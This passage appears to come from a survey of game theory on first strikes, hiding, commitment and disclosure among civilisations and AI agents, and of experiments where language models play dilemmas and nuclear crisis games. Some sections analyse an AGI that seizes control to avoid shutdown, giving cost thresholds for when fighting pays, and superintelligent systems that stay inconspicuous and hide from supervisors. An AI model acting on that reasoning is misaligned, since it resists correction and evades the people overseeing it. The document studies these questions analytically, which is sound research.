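Striking looks most justified when the counterpart is certain to attack. Dam considers a counterpart that attacks in every later step and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent's own strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time, and a is 0.9.

Over two later steps, an agent that neither strikes nor collaborates can expect 1.91 steps (1 + 0.9 + 0.008). An agent that strikes can expect 2.63 steps, because it will probably destroy the counterpart before the first attack. The margin is 0.722 and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

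| Later steps | Margin for striking (m) | Most that unseen agents could reverse, a(n − 1) | Threshold | Threshold if unseen agents never help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls over long horizons because the margin stops growing. Even without enemies, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of perishing in each step, so removing the aggressor can never gain it much more than seven steps, while a powerful protector could gain it almost 180 steps. The fall in the threshold depends on nearly perfect help being possible. If help could raise the agent's chance of surviving a step to at most 95 per cent, the threshold over 200 steps would be about 0.30.

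Above the threshold, striking may still be the better choice. An agent with evidence about what unseen agents would do can use it as usual. For example, if it knows that they only attack and that their actions do not depend on its own, striking this aggressor remains better no matter how likely they are to act. The threshold, which is always below one half, applies to arguments that claim to need no assumptions about third parties. It is also based on a worst case, in which a protector helps only agents that refrain from striking and leaves the others to die. Few realistic beliefs would include such a protector.

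An argument for striking is more robust if unseen agents are far away. If the agent could be sure that any reply from an unseen agent would take at least five steps, the threshold over six steps would rise from 0.398 to 0.768. But Dam's premise is that an agent can never rule out an unseen agent nearby.

### Restraint is no safer an assumption

The same formula limits arguments for holding back. Suppose the counterpart attacks only if the agent strikes it first, and the other numbers stay the same. Without third parties, holding back beats striking by 2.71 steps to 2.63 over two later steps. The margin, and therefore the threshold, is only about 0.08 because most strikes would destroy the counterpart before it could retaliate. This threshold is far lower than the one for striking the aggressor, so an agent that holds back because this counterpart is harmless if left alone is relying heavily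 on unseen agents not to interfere.

Collaboration can do better if unseen agents never help, because the agent then has no other source of protection to lose. Consider a partner that returns collaboration and guarantees that the agent gets through all 60 later steps. The threshold for collaborating with it rather than doing neither is 0.459, and this rises to 0.85 if unseen agents never help.

A strike can make unseen agents more dangerous to the agent that launches it, but Dam shows that it can also protect that agent, through a mechanism called displacement. Suppose a strong hostile agent has found this agent and has one attack to use. A weak hostile agent has not found it yet but would notice a strike. The strong agent's attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the weak agent's has a 10 per cent chance.

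If the agent does nothing, the strong hostile agent attacks it, because that attack is worth 0.891 and the best target elsewhere is worth 0.847. If the agent strikes its counterpart, the weak hostile agent notices and attacks the agent before the strong one would. The agent is then less likely to be there when the strong attack arrives, which lowers the value of that attack to 0.803, so the strong hostile agent attacks elsewhere. On average, the agent is there at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does not, even though its counterpart was never going to attack.

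The strong attacker went elsewhere because the agent had attracted a weak enemy that made it a less valuable target, not because the agent had frightened or harmed the attacker. The example needs precise conditions, since a target elsewhere worth 0.9 would have drawn the strong attacker away in any case, and one worth 0.7 would not have drawn it away. An attacker that could easily strike repeatedly would also have no need to choose between targets. But the example refutes the claim that unseen hostile agents always make striking more dangerous.

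Dam's results show that an argument based only on the counterpart, whether for attack or for restraint, fails if the agent thinks there is an even chance that a third party will act. The exception is when the agent knows that every other course would destroy it. The results do not show which course the agent should take.

### Hiding

An agent that wants to avoid unseen enemies may also try to hide. Ou finds that the Dark Forest argument supports hiding more strongly than striking. Hiding is better than broadcasting when the extra risk of destruction from broadcasting, multiplied by M, is larger than the benefits of contact plus the cost of hiding.

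Suppose that broadcasting raises the chance of being found from 1 to 6 per cent, that one civilisation in ten is hostile, and that strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time. Being found then carries a 7 per cent risk of destruction. If M, the loss from being destroyed, is 1,000, broadcasting adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.07 × 1,000, or 3.5. Hiding is better if the value of contact and the drawbacks of hiding add up to less than that. M does not cancel out here, because a civilisation that hides well escapes most of the danger. In the simulation in which striking died out, the share of civilisations that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less.

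The conclusion changes if contact is valuable enough. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* models societies that may be friendly or belligerent and weighs the gains from contact against the losses. In its solution, a society sends signals at random, with a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That frequency can be extremely small, but there are so many stars to choose from that it still supports some active searching.

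Hiding differs from restraint because a hidden agent can still strike. A hidden agent also can't show others that it is harmless by being visibly unprepared, as security-seekers did in Baliga and Sjöström's preparation game, and anyone who finds it may reasonably suspect an ambush. The weakest marksman in the three-way duel instead stands in plain sight and declines to fire. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) notes Donald Knuth's observation that a player who passes gives an opponent concerned with survival no reason to shoot back.

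### Superintelligent systems that stay inconspicuous

Some writers have applied the Dark Forest argument to AI. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Naudé argues that any advanced civilisation humans encounter in space is likely to be an artificial general intelligence, and uses the Dark Forest argument to explain why it would be dangerous. The investor Albert Wenger applies the argument to systems on Earth in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on the blog Continuations.

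Wenger opposes a national project to build a single superintelligent system and thinks several would be safer, because each would know that the others might destroy it if it tried to dominate. Even a system that did not share human goals might therefore gather enough resources to pursue its aims but not enough to attract attention. Wenger acknowledges that having many systems could also lead to bad outcomes, such as an alliance against humanity, but finds it somewhat reassuring that a stable balance might emerge.

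The models support only part of this. Fear of detection can keep agents quiet, but staying small makes them vulnerable if they are found. In a second simulation by Ou, civilisations grow at different rates and decide by calculating the risks. Those that are not hostile strike 68 per cent of the civilisations they find that are at most a fifth of their size, but only 1 per cent of their equals. Small civilisations are harder to find but safer to attack, so a system that limited its own growth would have to stay hidden from larger ones.

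An agent might also gather resources secretly instead of doing without them. Wenger's argument gives it a reason to be inconspicuous, which requires doing without resources only if growth is hard to conceal. Systems that hide from one another would be harder for people to supervise.

The forum post *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* extends the idea to watchers that may not exist. It suggests that civilisations could stay mostly silent so that misaligned AI systems would not know who was out there, which might discourage reckless behaviour. This would work if the systems expected unseen watchers to punish aggression. Dam's results show that uncertainty about watchers is not enough, since a system could equally expect the watchers to attack it for holding back.

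### Agents on shared networks

AI agents on a shared network differ from distant civilisations in ways that both favour and discourage restraint. The set of agents is often open, because new agents can join at any time and one program can run under many names. Replies can arrive almost immediately, so Dam's lower thresholds apply. An operator, a security team or another agent is also very likely to act within any long period. On a busy network, the probability that somebody acts will often be above one half, and any argument for or against restraint must then depend on what third parties tend to do.

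Two premises of the Dark Forest argument are weaker on networks. There is some authority, because owners, hosting companies and courts can punish attackers, and fast communication makes retaliation more effective. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, each side receives 3 per round under mutual restraint and 1 under mutual conflict, while a successful betrayer receives 4. If the victim responds to one strike by striking forever, restraint is the better choice when the next round is worth at least a third as much as the present one. For civilisations that discount the future by 1 per cent a year, this requires a round trip of less than about 110 years. The delay is negligible for agents on a network, but to retaliate, the victim must still survive the strike and know who was responsible.

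Whether others can trace a strike may matter more than how fast they reply. In the first example of the Hobbesian trap, with d = 10, µ = 0.4 and costs uniform between 0 and 8, every agent strikes. If third parties sometimes identify and punish an agent that strikes, even in self-defence, the expected punishment raises every agent's cost of striking by the same amount.

| Expected punishment | What agents do in equilibrium |
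|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | All strike |
| Between 0.4 and 2 | All hold, or all strike |
| Above 2 | All hold |

If others trace 30 per cent of strikes and punish each traced strike with a loss of 10, the expected punishment is 3 and no agent strikes. Most attackers would still escape punishment, but the risk deters the few aggressors, so the other agents no longer need to fear an attack.

Mistaken blame weakens this effect. If an agent that holds has a 15 per cent chance of being punished for another agent's strike, striking adds only 1.5 to its expected punishment, and all the agents could again end up striking. Excusing self-defence has a similar result, because an agent that is certain of an attack would then risk no punishment by striking, so fear could still lead everyone to strike.

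Dam describes a 2020 model by Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky in which a defender cannot be sure who attacked it. When one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so attacking becomes safer for them. An open roster could make this worse, because the defender cannot list all the suspects.

Ou's simulations also suggest that civilisations strike less when third parties might see them. In the first, striking persisted among non-hostile civilisations only when hostile ones were common, strikes nearly always succeeded and no third party could see them. In the second, when each strike had a 60 per cent chance of exposing the attacker, the typical share of discoveries that led to a strike fell from 36 to 14 per cent. Strong civilisations still attacked some weaker ones, because they had little to fear from anyone who saw them.

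## What AI agents could disclose or commit to

People and states cannot let others inspect their thinking, and they can usually break their promises. AI agents might overcome both limits, because one program can read another's code before acting, and an owner can deploy an agent whose code fixes in advance how it will respond. Whether these abilities would end the Hobbesian trap depends on why the agents would otherwise fight.

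### Why rational agents fight

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) why rational states fight when war destroys resources they could have shared. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) summarises his three explanations: states may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a settlement, or they may want something they cannot divide.

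Clifton sets indivisibility aside, using a reply from Powell. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 10, agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war, and would each lose 2 by fighting. War is worth 4 to the stronger country and 2 to the weaker, while a lottery with the same odds is worth 6 and 4. The loser of the lottery would still have to give up the territory, so the difficulty is committing to accept the result.

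In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) extend the analysis to artificial general intelligences (AGIs). They call a conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome. They list four causes of conflict.

| Cause | Example | Can disclosure or commitment remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that agents will not disclose | A security-seeker keeps its type secret | Yes, if it can prove its type safely |
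| Inability to commit | A rising agent cannot bind itself to today's deal | Yes, if the commitment lasts |
| Miscoordination | Two security-seekers could both hold, but each expects a strike | Not by themselves |
| Preferences for conflict | An agent wants its counterpart to suffer | No |

Two security-seeking agents that proved their types to each other would still be in a stag hunt, where restraint is the best choice for each only if the other is likely enough to show restraint too. An agent that fights out of spite may not even see conflict as a loss, so its developers would have to prevent that preference from arising in training. A committed aggressor is a more hopeful case, because even it prefers mutual restraint to mutual striking.

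### Programs that hold only for each other

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit computer programs that act for them and can read each other's code. One such program would be "hold if my counterpart's code is identical to mine, and otherwise strike".

In the first example of the Hobbesian trap (d = 10, µ = 0.4 and costs uniform between 0 and 8), every agent strikes and an agent with cost c gets −c. If both submit this program, both hold and get 0. An agent that submits a different program faces a strike and can do no better than −c. Even a committed aggressor therefore does best by submitting the program, because no counterpart will hold while the aggressor strikes. Neither agent has to learn what kind of agent it faces. With the best exchange of messages in the same example, both agents held in only 44 per cent of encounters.

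Aggressive agents in a game of chicken have less to gain from the program. With µ = 10, d = 4 and costs up to 12, an agent with a cost of 1 expects a payoff of 3.4 from striking in the ordinary equilibrium. It would still adopt the program if its counterpart had, but it would prefer that neither could. It might therefore try to commit to striking before its counterpart commits to anything. Clifton calls this a commitment race, in which each driver hurries to throw out the steering wheel first. Transparency can help prevent such commitments, because a country that watches its rival closely can spot a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But it can also encourage them, because a driver has little reason to throw out the wheel if nobody is watching.

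Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the program is also fragile, because agents built for different purposes will have different code. They describe a more robust program by Oesterheld that holds with 1 per cent probability and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation contains another, but every level has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain, so it stops after 100 levels on average. Against a program that always strikes, Oesterheld's program strikes 99 per cent of the time. In the example, only the one agent in 2,000 with a cost below 0.004 would gain by exploiting the others.

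### Proving that one is not an aggressor

Suppose agents cannot bind their future actions but can prove facts about their types. A security-seeker can then prove that its cost of striking is at least 0.4, which no committed aggressor can do. If every security-seeker does this, any agent that stays silent must be an aggressor. Two security-seekers can therefore safely hold when they meet, which happens in about 90 per cent of encounters.

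Silence looks suspicious, so every agent with something reassuring to show will show it. Economists call this unravelling. Unravelling can fail if disclosure is dangerous. Suppose an agent can prove its type only by revealing its code, and the code also shows how to disable it. A counterpart that reads the code and then strikes causes an extra loss of 10.

When aggressors make up 5 per cent of the population, a security-seeker that would lose 0.5 by fighting has an expected loss of 0.05 × (0.5 + 10), or 0.525, if it discloses, where 10 is the extra loss from disclosing to an aggressor. It therefore stays silent and fights, as does every type that would lose less than about 0.53 by fighting. This enlarges the group of silent agents that strike, which makes disclosure more dangerous for types that would lose slightly more by fighting. After eight rounds of this reasoning, nobody discloses and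 everybody strikes. If the extra loss were below 7.6, secrecy would not spread and every security-seeker could disclose.

An agent can protect itself by disclosing only to a counterpart that discloses too. An aggressor with a similar flaw would then have to expose itself to learn anything. But an aggressor without one could accept the exchange, read the other agent's code and strike. The agent must therefore also make disclosure conditional on what the counterpart will do.

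### Disclosure with conditions attached

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), each agent learns its private type, then submits a program with one rule for disclosing that type and another for choosing an action. If the counterpart has submitted the agreed program, the agent discloses its type and both carry out the actions agreed for their two types. Otherwise, the agent discloses nothing and punishes the counterpart.

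Their example is a dispute between two countries. Country A offers country B a share of a territory worth 1, and B accepts or goes to war. With illustrative numbers, each side loses 0.1 if they fight. B wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B's army is strong. B also has a weak point in one of two places. If A attacks the right place, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.15, but A loses 0.2 if it attacks the wrong one, so A will not guess.

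A's best offer is 0.2, which a weak B accepts, but a strong B goes to war. A strong B could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, and A would then offer 0.6. But the inspectors would also find B's weak point, and A would attack it.

| What a strong B does | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses nothing and fights | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Discloses without conditions | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Discloses only if A has committed to offer 0.7 and leave the weak point alone | 0.7 | 0.3 |

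Conditional disclosure thus prevents a war that unconditional disclosure could not. In an earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) show that simpler methods are enough if B has no weak point or can prove its strength without revealing the weak point. A strong B would then simply disclose its strength. But AI agents may not be able to prove their strength without also revealing their weak points. A neural network without distinct modules, for example, might have to share all its parameters to prove anything about its aims.

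### What the theorem allows

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these programs can support any payoffs that satisfy two conditions. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan for the agents' types would produce them. They must also give every type at least as much as it could get under punishment. For two agents, let xᵢ(tᵢ) be the agreed payoff of agent i when its type is tᵢ. There must be a punishment τⱼ, which can depend on the punisher's type, such that

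xᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(tⱼ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(a, τⱼ(tⱼ), tᵢ, tⱼ) for every type tᵢ,

where the sum runs over the counterpart's types and a is agent i's action.

The proof is short. If both agents submit the agreed program, they learn each other's types and carry out the plan. If one submits anything else, it learns nothing about its counterpart and faces the punishment. By the inequality, it then gets no more than the agreed payoff, so it has no reason to deviate. The punisher has to keep its type hidden even after cooperation has failed, because a deviator that knew it might find a better response.

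An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges (2013) covered commitments without verified disclosure. It required that no type gain by posing as another. The example fails this condition because a weak B would get 0.7 instead of 0.3 by claiming to be strong. With verification, a weak B could not gain from that false claim.

The theorem establishes which agreements are possible but doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. If A must offer B a share equal to B's exact chance of winning, A gets 0.62 on average, less than the 0.68 it expects when nobody can disclose anything. A accepts because B would answer a refusal with war, which would leave A with 0.52. A would rather offer B only what a war is worth to B, which gives A 0.72. Both deals avoid war, but if each side commits to the one it prefers, they may fight anyway.

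DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version in which the programs need not be identical. Each program simulates the other to check whether it would disclose and cooperate. Occasionally a program discloses and cooperates without checking, so that the simulations end, and a shared random signal makes both programs skip the check on the same occasions. Skipping the check lets a deviator gain a little. If the chance of skipping is 1 per cent, the gain is at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

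### Can agents verify enough?

All of this assumes that each agent can read the other's program, that disclosed types are genuine, and that the agents share a prior. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. An agent would have to prove that the code it shows is the code that controls it. The other agent might also read the first agent's type from that code before disclosing anything in return.

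One proposal is for agents to put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other's full code but could report only what the agents had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it. The agents would not need a mediator to judge their dispute, but both would have to trust the box, and an agent skilled at breaking into computers might break into it.

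Agents built by separate developers may also be unable to recognise each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects on similar grounds to schemes that require agents to reveal their source code or commitment strategies. Agents that simulate each other instead of comparing code have less need for common standards, but they must still be able to run each other's programs.

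Even with full access, verification may take too much computation. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* notes that an inspector must work out how well an agent could do with and without a fight to know whether it would gain by fighting. This can be as hard as solving the agent's planning problem, which in the worst case may take time that grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead. But worst-case results cover arbitrary agents, and an agent that wants its counterpart's trust can choose a design that is easy to check. The counterpart also needs to know only what the agent will do in this encounter, which may be much simpler than everything it wants.

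Timing is a harder problem. Clifton and colleagues warn that competition among the first powerful AI systems may make it risky to adopt tools for cooperation. An agent that opens its code before others can do the same accepts the risk of exposure without gaining any reassurance about them. Developers could reduce this danger by making their systems open to inspection before those systems are powerful enough to threaten each other.

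Agents might also disarm in small steps. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a process in which players take turns giving up options, and each verifies the other's last step before taking the next. AI agents could do this by committing lines of code that rule out particular strategies. The sequence of steps must give neither side a reason to stop halfway, and determining whether such a sequence exists is computationally hard in general.

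### Would an AI keep its promises?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an If Anyone Builds It web page by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI system would break a promise to humans once it benefited from doing so. The researchers think human honour evolved as a shortcut for protecting one's reputation, and that training is unlikely to reproduce it. A young AI system might promise humanity a share of its future resources, but once it became superintelligent, nobody could punish it for keeping everything. It might be able to bind itself to its promise, but humans could not distinguish a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake.

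The researchers accept that two superintelligences could make lasting deals, provided each could read and understand the other's mind. In 2014 MIRI described FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. An agent has a reason to keep its promises to a counterpart that could have detected a false one.

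The objection is therefore weaker between AI agents of similar ability than between AI and humans. It applies again when one agent understands the other much better than the other understands it. An agent's commitment is also worth little if its owner can retrain the agent to ignore it.

### Opaque agents and misjudged odds

Without disclosure, war involving AI may be more likely than war between states. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's analysis to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly equal power. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake. Sides that agree on their chances of winning can find a deal that both prefer to war. But if each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each demands at least 56 per cent of the total (70 per cent of the remaining 80), and no deal is possible. At this level of destruction, bargaining fails whenever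 the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent.

Goldstein expects large disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. People understand little about how AI systems reach their goals, and the systems may use surprising strategies in new situations. There would also be no earlier wars between AI and humans to learn from. This uncertainty makes bluffing easier, and humans who see AI systems as mere tools may overestimate their own chances.

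Much of this applies to conflict between AI agents. They too may be opaque and unpredictable in new settings, and they may have no history of fighting each other. But some of Goldstein's reasons concern differences between humans and machines, such as how fast they decide and how they interpret evidence. Two agents with similar training might judge the odds in similar ways. They might also be able to agree on a simulation of the conflict, as in Clifton's example of two countries that trust the same war simulator.

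Goldstein adds that wars stay limited when both sides recognise the same stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so they and humans could not agree to spare each other's. Two AI agents would have more in common and might more easily recognise shared limits, such as leaving each other's backups alone.

### When one side is known to gain by fighting

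The confrontation model in *Formal Analysis* considers an AGI that humans might shut down. The AGI gets 1 in every step that it operates and values each step at γ times the one before. While it cooperates, it has a chance s of being shut down in each step. It can instead take control, which always succeeds, costs K and uses up the first step. Its gain from fighting is

Δ = γ/(1 − γ) − K − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)).

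With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, an AGI benefits from fighting if K, its loss from fighting, is below 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance, K must be below 3.7. An AGI with γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance would not fight even if K were zero, because it gives too little weight to the future.

According to the paper's main theorem, there is no stable peace if both sides know that Δ is zero or more. Humans expect the AGI to fight, so they try to shut it down first, and the AGI fights back. If Δ is negative, mutual trust can be an equilibrium. (At exactly zero, cooperation is still one of the AGI's best choices, so a peaceful equilibrium exists, but nothing holds the AGI to it.)

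The result depends on treating the chance of shutdown as fixed. If humans could promise never to shut the AGI down, s would be zero and Δ would be −1 − K, so the AGI would not want to fight. In the payoff table's terms, it is a security-seeker that fights out of fear. But the promise would have to be very reliable. With γ = 0.99 and K = 10, the AGI gains by fighting once the chance of shutdown exceeds about 0.12 per cent per step. Even with no risk of shutdown, an AGI could gain by fighting if it wanted more than humans would ever allow.

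The basic logic carries over to two AI agents. If one agent is known to gain by striking a counterpart that holds, a security-seeker will strike that agent in self-defence. But the model contains no binding programs, which could make even the first agent hold. It also assumes that an attack always succeeds. An attack may fail between agents of similar strength, which lowers Δ.

*Formal Analysis* conjectures that a single AGI with a non-negative Δ could destabilise a world with several AGIs. Some conflict then seems likely, but it need not spread to every AGI, as the earlier example with few low-cost types showed.

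Agents that can prove their own Δ is negative have a reason to do so, which makes silence look like evidence of aggression. That inference is weaker if many agents are known to be unable to provide such proof. A counterpart that ignores this may attack a peaceful agent only because that agent was not built to provide it.

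## How language models act when the other side's aims are uncertain

Game theory shows what a rational agent should do when it cannot observe its counterpart's aims, while experiments show how language models, which run most current AI agents, act in written scenarios. Few of the experiments published in 2025 and 2026 hide the counterpart's aims. Most state what is at stake or describe the other side's character, so they test restraint more than the ability to infer a counterpart's aims.

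### Dilemmas built from AI risks

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 one-off dilemmas. The dilemmas are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 ways AI could cause harm. The language model GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks that involve several parties, matched each to the simple games that fit it, and wrote a story for each match. It also graded the stories, and 85 per cent passed. The final set includes 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice.

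Each story describes how good or bad all four outcomes would be, so only the other side's choice is unknown. The uncooperative action is often something other than an attack, such as deploying a risky system. In the main tests, two copies of the same model each chose once, without communicating.

The copies reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemma they did so 47 per cent of the time, although in equilibrium they never would. The figures were 57 per cent in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and 77 per cent in chicken. (In chicken, one side giving way often has the same total payoff as mutual restraint, so this figure includes some one-sided concessions.)

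Comparing games helps separate fear from greed as motives for defecting. In a stag hunt the only selfish reason to defect is fear, in chicken it is greed, and in the prisoner's dilemma both reasons apply.

| Model | Stag hunt (fear) | Chicken (gain) | Prisoner's dilemma (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 91% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 91% | 18% |
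| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 36% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 54% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 | 57% | 77% | 47% |

On this reading, GPT-5.2 defects mainly from fear and Qwen3 8B mainly for gain. But payoffs cannot fully explain the models' behavior, because Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 both cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would do the opposite. The two models may be responding to the moral tone of the stories.

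The models' written reasoning is less useful for telling fear from greed. Cobben and colleagues sorted about 12,000 reasoning records from four models and found that the models wrote about maximising their own payoff much more often when the outcome was bad. But either fear or greed can lead an agent to maximise its payoff.

### What made models more cooperative

Cobben and colleagues added institutions to the stories by extending the prompts given to six models. The most effective was a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side, which raised the share of best outcomes from 62 to about 93 per cent. The prompts described the mediator as trustworthy, so part of the gain may come from the models' readiness to follow recommendations. Binding contracts raised the share by only 3 percentage points on average.

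In the game of chicken, crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with non-binding messages. This happened because models that read that the other side would swerve often drove straight on, and both copies did this. The result fits the theory of strategic substitutes, in which a player has reason to attack a counterpart that seems harmless.

### A repeated choice between attacking and doing nothing

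In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two copies of a model chose simultaneously in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, but gave no numerical payoffs and no hint that the other agent might have different aims. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents were told only that the number of periods was unknown.

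Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there were exactly ten periods, or letting them post public messages. Four models each played 20 games under each condition, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Ten periods, known | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
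| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

When the agents don't know when the game will end, lasting peace and immediate attack can both be equilibria, so either result is consistent with theory. When they do know, the only equilibrium is for both to attack in the first period. Attacking in the last period is certain to benefit the attacker, which removes the reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. All 80 games with a known end finished in an attack, but 20 stayed peaceful for at least one period, and in 28 only one agent attacked, so at most 52 matched the equilibrium exactly.

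Adding a third agent raises the risk of an attack even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. If agents had attacked independently at the same rates as in the basic game, about 71 per cent of the three-agent games would have ended in an attack. In fact, 81 per cent did, so the agents also became somewhat more likely to attack.

In Chupilkin's basic game, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period. When agents could send messages, 33 of the 34 attacks did. Agents could read a message only in the period after the sender posted it, so most of the reduction in attacks came before anyone had read one. Knowing that they could communicate, or some other difference in the prompt, seems to have made the agents more peaceful.

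Chupilkin also classified the agents' private reasoning. In the basic game, 28 per cent of entries were precautionary, and 51 per cent favoured testing cooperation because the game's end was unknown. These figures do not show what proportion of attacks were made from fear, because most entries came from peaceful games, which lasted ten periods. If every decision produced one entry, at least two fifths of the precautionary entries came from games in which nobody attacked. The classification also had no separate category for gain, and some entries gave both precaution and gain as motives. In a three-agent game, for example, GPT-5 wrote that attacking gave it the best outcome if the others did nothing and avoided the worst if they attacked.

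### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) makes the motives easier to tell apart because its scenarios give the players different reasons to attack. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

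Each side knew the military balance and the other's recent announcements and actions, and read an intelligence profile of the opposing leader. One profile described an erratic leader with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and noted gaps in the intelligence. The opponent's aims were uncertain, but the prompt contained strong hints about them.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random accident made its chosen action more severe. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

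In the scenario built on fear of a first strike, the opponent might launch within hours, and whoever struck first would probably survive. Against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, reasoning that acting on faulty intelligence could cause the war it was trying to avoid. Gemini then de-escalated too, and Claude gradually gained an advantage and won. Against GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn, reasoning that it was running out of time to strike first.

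Other attacks had little to do with fear of being struck. In a contest for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and used a nuclear weapon because it would otherwise lose the whole prize. In the scenarios about a rising power and a declining one, models in every game argued for acting before the balance shifted, which is the preventive motive. However, the prompt had suggested this idea, and Claude cited the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

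The rules also help explain why no model made concessions. The side that took the more severe action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The scenarios also presented backing down as disastrous. Payne specifies no payoffs beyond winning and computes no equilibrium, so the results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than rational players would have been.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. When there was no deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and usually held back from using nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in all of them. This resembles the theoretical result that peace is fragile when a relationship is about to end. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, several of which threatened the player's survival.

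Opponents did not expect the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats, predicted restraint, and lost to a nuclear attack on the next move. The record was accurate, but it came from turns when the deadline was not yet close.

With so few games, chance could explain many of the differences between models. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, describes similar spirals in exercises with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, even when the models were aware of the risk of escalation. He calls this evidence anecdotal. Press coverage was less cautious, and Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, mention headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI systems.

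### Opponents with hidden types

The experiment closest to a Bayesian game is in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026). Three models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played repeated two-action games against an opponent whose type they did not know. In the main tests of this kind, the researchers told the model that the opponent was one of two types and showed it all the opponent's past moves. They ran 800 games, asked the models which type they faced, and trained simple classifiers to infer the type from the models' internal activity.

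When the types differed only in how often they chose each action, and the prompt gave those frequencies, the classifiers were right more than 75 per cent of the time for the larger models. When the types differed in their payoffs, accuracy was much lower and sometimes close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. A model then had the harder task of working out how each type would play before comparing this with the opponent's moves, as an agent must when it infers a stranger's aims.

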